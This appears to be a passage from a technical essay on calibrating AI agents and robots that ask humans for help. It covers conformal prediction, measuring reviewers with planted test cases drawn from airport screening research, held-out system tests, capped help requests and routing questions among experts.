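A user who wants 90% success should run this agent at 95% coverage, which raises the share of missions with questions from 30% to half. None of the four settings guarantees 95% success. If the operator doesn't know the help rate h, ε′ = ε − (1 − $a_L$) is always strict enough, because h can't exceed 1. For a kitchen robot with an 85% target, this formula gives 90% coverage.

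Either part of the calculation can be wrong by chance. KnowNo's coverage holds with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set, and the accuracy limit holds with 95% probability. Both therefore hold with at least 94% probability.

This method assumes that people answer planted and real requests equally well, instead of assuming faithful help. The planted cases therefore need the same mix as the real ones. If the operator plants only cases where the agent's first choice is wrong, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, the operator measures a catch rate, which can be far below a.

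A realistic mix has a different weakness, which is that someone can pass without reading the cases. If the need rate is 2%, a person who accepts every first choice is right 98% of the time and has about a 30% chance of passing the 59-case test. The bound is still valid, since this person's accuracy is 98%, but it would fail once the agent moved to harder work, and no one could tell this from the test result.

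An operator can't plant test requests about a user's preferences, such as whether they like peanut butter, because only the user knows the answer. Repeating an earlier question would show whether the user answers consistently, but careless answers can be consistent too.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airport security has long relied on planted cases. A system called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, then records whether the screener notices them. These images are usually inserted for 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser (2023) in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

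Collecting 59 planted cases at that rate takes between 1,475 and 5,900 requests. A robot that asked ten questions a day would need about five months even at the 4% rate. Planting one case for every four real requests would cut this to a month, but would give the person 25% more questions to answer.

Buser analysed a large set of planted-image results from a European airport and concluded that they can validly measure how well screeners detect real threats. Buser checked this against covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean that two halves of the data agree perfectly about which screeners are better. An earlier analysis of up to seven months of cabin-baggage data had found values below 0.58. Planted cases can therefore measure individuals, but only with a lot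 of data.

Planted images can also overstate accuracy if people recognise them as planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. About 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it was projected onto a bag.

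Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats. If they had caught every flawed image because it looked odd, their rate on the realistic ones would have been about 82% (0.54/0.66). That is a worst case, since screeners won't always recognize an odd-looking image as planted. A household robot's planted question about an object that isn't in the kitchen would be just as easy to spot. An operator can limit the error by reusing real past requests and checking some results covertly, as airports do.

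Planted cases also change how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, planted targets raised the detection of real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from making targets seem more common, but it also depended on whether the real targets resembled the planted ones. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, a rise that could be due to chance.

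This is good for safety but complicates the measurement. The measured accuracy applies only while the planting continues, so if an operator tests people for a month and then stops, their accuracy may fall. If most planted cases are of one kind, the measurement will overstate accuracy on the other kinds, by about nine points in this experiment.

The size of the benefit may also differ outside the laboratory. In the first of these experiments, 50 planted trials among 250 real ones raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, and airports plant targets far less often. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, but other differences between the airports could explain part of that gap. A conformal kitchen robot would probably benefit less, because its first choice is already wrong in more than a third of its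 requests.

An accuracy limit could also be too high if it is based only on the sites that report their results and the others perform worse. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that individual airports had failed to send their planted-image results to the national database as the rules required. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport screening, issued new procedures in October 2016.

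### Testing the agent and the person together

An operator can test how often tasks succeed with the agent and the person working together, instead of measuring the person separately. The operator chooses a threshold on one group of tasks, freezes it, and has people answer the agent's requests on a second group. With 400 test tasks and an 85% target, about 88% of tasks must succeed for the 95% lower confidence limit to reach the target. A system with a true success rate of 87%, like the rate of correct plans in KnowNo's kitchen, would usually fail this test.

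READY, the procedure that Chatrath and colleagues used for clinical audits, works this way, and their results show why the second group matters. When they chose thresholds that just met the target on the first 375 cases, only 46% of the combinations of system and target passed on the other 375. When they aimed five percentage points above the target, 95% passed.

READY can use measured review results, but the clinical audits assumed a success rate for human review, normally 90%. Lowering the assumed rate to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points and produced the 77.5% ceiling on reliability mentioned earlier. The ceiling was 80.5% at an assumed rate of 85%, while at 90% some systems still met the highest reliability target tested, 85%.

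Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest review success rate at which each system would still pass. The table gives four of these break-even rates for a 76% target. The last column, calculated separately, shows how many planted cases a reviewer would have to answer without a mistake to support the break-even rate with 95% confidence.

| System | Cases sent to review | Lowest sufficient review success | Planted cases needed |
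|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 66.1% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 69.0% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 80.5% | 14 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 89.0% | 26 |

The break-even value is how good reviewers have to be, and an operator can often check whether they meet it more easily than measure exactly how good they are. But no reviewer would have been good enough for GLM-5.2 at this target. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review, and its estimated success rate of 76.2% was too close to the target for 375 cases to confirm that it met it.

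Conformal risk control is another way to calibrate the final outcome. It extends conformal prediction from missing options to any bounded loss, which here is 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. With $N$ calibration tasks and an observed failure rate $\hat R(\lambda)$ at threshold λ, it picks the least cautious threshold for which

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{N+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

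With 400 tasks and ε = 0.15, this allows 59 failures, while the held-out test allows about 47. But the guarantee is weaker, because the failure rate stays below ε on average over calibration sets, not with 95% confidence for the operator's own set.

The standard proof also requires that a more cautious threshold never turns a success into a failure. Human error breaks this condition, because an extra request can get a wrong answer on a task the agent would have done correctly on its own. A held-out test doesn't need this condition, and neither does Liu and colleagues' method, which tests every candidate threshold separately.

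Both methods need people's answers, which can be expensive to collect. If a person only reviews finished work, one recorded answer per case may work for every threshold. But a conformal robot's list of options changes with the threshold, and in a multi-step task each answer changes what happens next, so the operator has to repeat the tasks with people at each threshold under consideration.

### When the request load changes

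A whole-system test drops the assumption of faithful help but assumes that people will later work under the same conditions as during the test, including the same number of requests. In the earlier invented example of the tiring reviewer, an operator who measured accuracy at 20 requests a day and then raised the number to 60 would expect 6 failures per 100 decisions but get 10.2.

The calibration tasks and the new tasks are no longer exchangeable because the person answering has less time or attention, even if the instructions and objects are the same. More calibration data from the lighter workload wouldn't help.

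Research on airport screeners suggests that task load affects human accuracy. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues followed 22 screeners who inspected bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, and 19 who stopped after 20. The hit rate held steady over time at low and average loads, but at high loads the screeners sped up and missed more. An accuracy measured at low load could therefore hold at average load but not at high load.

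One remedy is to test complete working days at the load the agent will create. Chatrath and colleagues require the unit of the test to match the unit of the claim, so that several cases from one patient don't count as independent evidence. By the same logic, answers a tired person gives in one afternoon are not independent, so the operator would have to sample many days and people. This is slow, and a new model or threshold may change the load and require the test to be repeated.

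*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* avoids a fixed assumption about the person by recalibrating continuously. It covers conversations in which a person and an AI system both propose sets of answers, and argues that calibrating in advance is infeasible there because each AI reply changes what the person does next. After each problem, the system learns the true answer and adjusts its thresholds. Without any assumptions about human behaviour, this controls how often the AI's set drops a right answer the person had proposed and how often it fails to supply one the person had missed.

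The guarantee needs the true answer after every problem, which a coding agent might get from a later test but a household robot often won't. It also covers only the AI's set, not the person's final choice. But in a study with crowd workers, tightening or loosening the limits shifted people's accuracy in predictable ways, so the set can influence the final choice.

Applying the same idea directly to task failures would be risky. If a system asked for help more often after each failure, it could tire the person, leading to more failures and still more requests.

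### Capping requests and reporting the errors

An operator can also fix the number of requests and report whatever error rate results. This keeps the load within the range in which the operator measured people's accuracy. It also limits the harm that careless answers can do. If the agent may ask about a share b of tasks, and acts alone and wrongly on a share e, then

$$e \le P(\text{failure}) \le e+b,$$

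however badly people answer. In the invented example, an agent that refers its 20 least certain decisions out of 100 makes 11 errors on the rest. Total failures therefore lie between 11 and 31.

This calculation doesn't require people to be reliable. The operator only has to assume that the agent's error rate on the tasks it keeps will stay the same, and can check this by auditing a sample. But if help requests are capped, an agent that has used them up has to act even when several options remain in the set, so ε no longer limits how often it acts alone and wrongly. The operator therefore has to measure e with the cap in force.

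Many errors can remain. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With a budget to review 20% of the answers, even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong ones unreviewed. Ranking by estimated risk left 60.5%, so a better error detector could hardly have helped.

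Choosing errors that a reviewer could correct did help. Some wrong answers, such as a figure miscopied from a table, have an obvious correction, while others overstate a finding in a way the evidence doesn't settle. Ranking by risk alone left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected. Multiplying risk by ease of correction and severity reduced this to 71.6%, because the budget covered about 102 correctable errors instead of 43.

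However, the second ranking sent none of the overstated findings to review, and the errors it left were more serious on average. Fixed rules decided which errors a reviewer could correct, so the figures don't include mistakes by real reviewers. A robot's operator would face a similar choice between many easy questions and a few about dangerous actions. Weighting severity more heavily would protect against the worst outcomes but might increase the total number of failures.

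The test also ranks a finished batch of answers, whereas a robot receives its tasks one at a time and can't know whether a more doubtful one will arrive later. If it reaches its daily cap on help requests by noon, it gets no help in the afternoon. A threshold that normally keeps requests below the cap would reduce this problem, and the cap would then take effect only on unusual days.

### Asking the right person, or several people

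When more than one person can answer, the prediction set can help decide whom to ask. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that uses each expert's past answers. When the set contains several options, the system measures each expert's accuracy on the past cases where both the right label and that expert's answer were among those options, then asks the most accurate expert.

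Suppose the prediction set for a picture contains "cat" and "dog". One expert is right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time between cats and dogs. Another is right 85% of the time overall and 92% between cats and dogs. The system asks the second expert, whose weakness at telling trucks from cars doesn't matter for this picture.

This method replaces a perfect helper with experts whose past errors predict their future ones. Recording those errors takes far less data than training a model to choose the expert. Bary and colleagues used 1,500 labels per expert for everyday photographs and 840 for skin lesions, compared with 50,000 and 8,000 for the trained methods. Accuracy was competitive on the photographs. On the skin lesions, it was higher than with any trained method for two of the three image classifiers. However, the nine skin experts were simulated, with accuracies between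 14% and 80%. Real specialists would probably differ less in accuracy, so choosing among them would help less.

The method also doesn't account for workload. If one person is best at most of the difficult distinctions, they will get most of the requests, and their past record may no longer predict their accuracy. Capping the number of requests per expert would spread the work, but some questions would then go to less suitable people.

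*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* presents a method for combining several people's answers. The method takes every expert's initial answer and discards those outside the prediction set. From the remaining experts, it picks the group most likely to be right, and they choose an answer from the set, typically by majority vote. In simulations based on real people's labels, this did better than picking a random group.

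Voting could restore much of the lost guarantee. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. For KnowNo's kitchen robot, this would raise the guaranteed success rate from 78% to 83%, but people would have to give about 200 answers per 100 tasks instead of 67.

The weak point of the paper's accuracy bound is its assumption that people's mistakes are independent. If all three people tend to accept the option the robot lists first, they will make the same mistakes, and the majority will be no better than one person. Showing each person the options in a different order might help. The operator can also avoid the assumption by sending planted cases to the whole panel and scoring the majority's answer. If the panel gets 59 out of 59 right, 0.95 is a valid lower limit for its accuracy even if its members' mistakes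 aren't independent.

Neither method helps when the question is what a particular user wants, because only that user can answer it.
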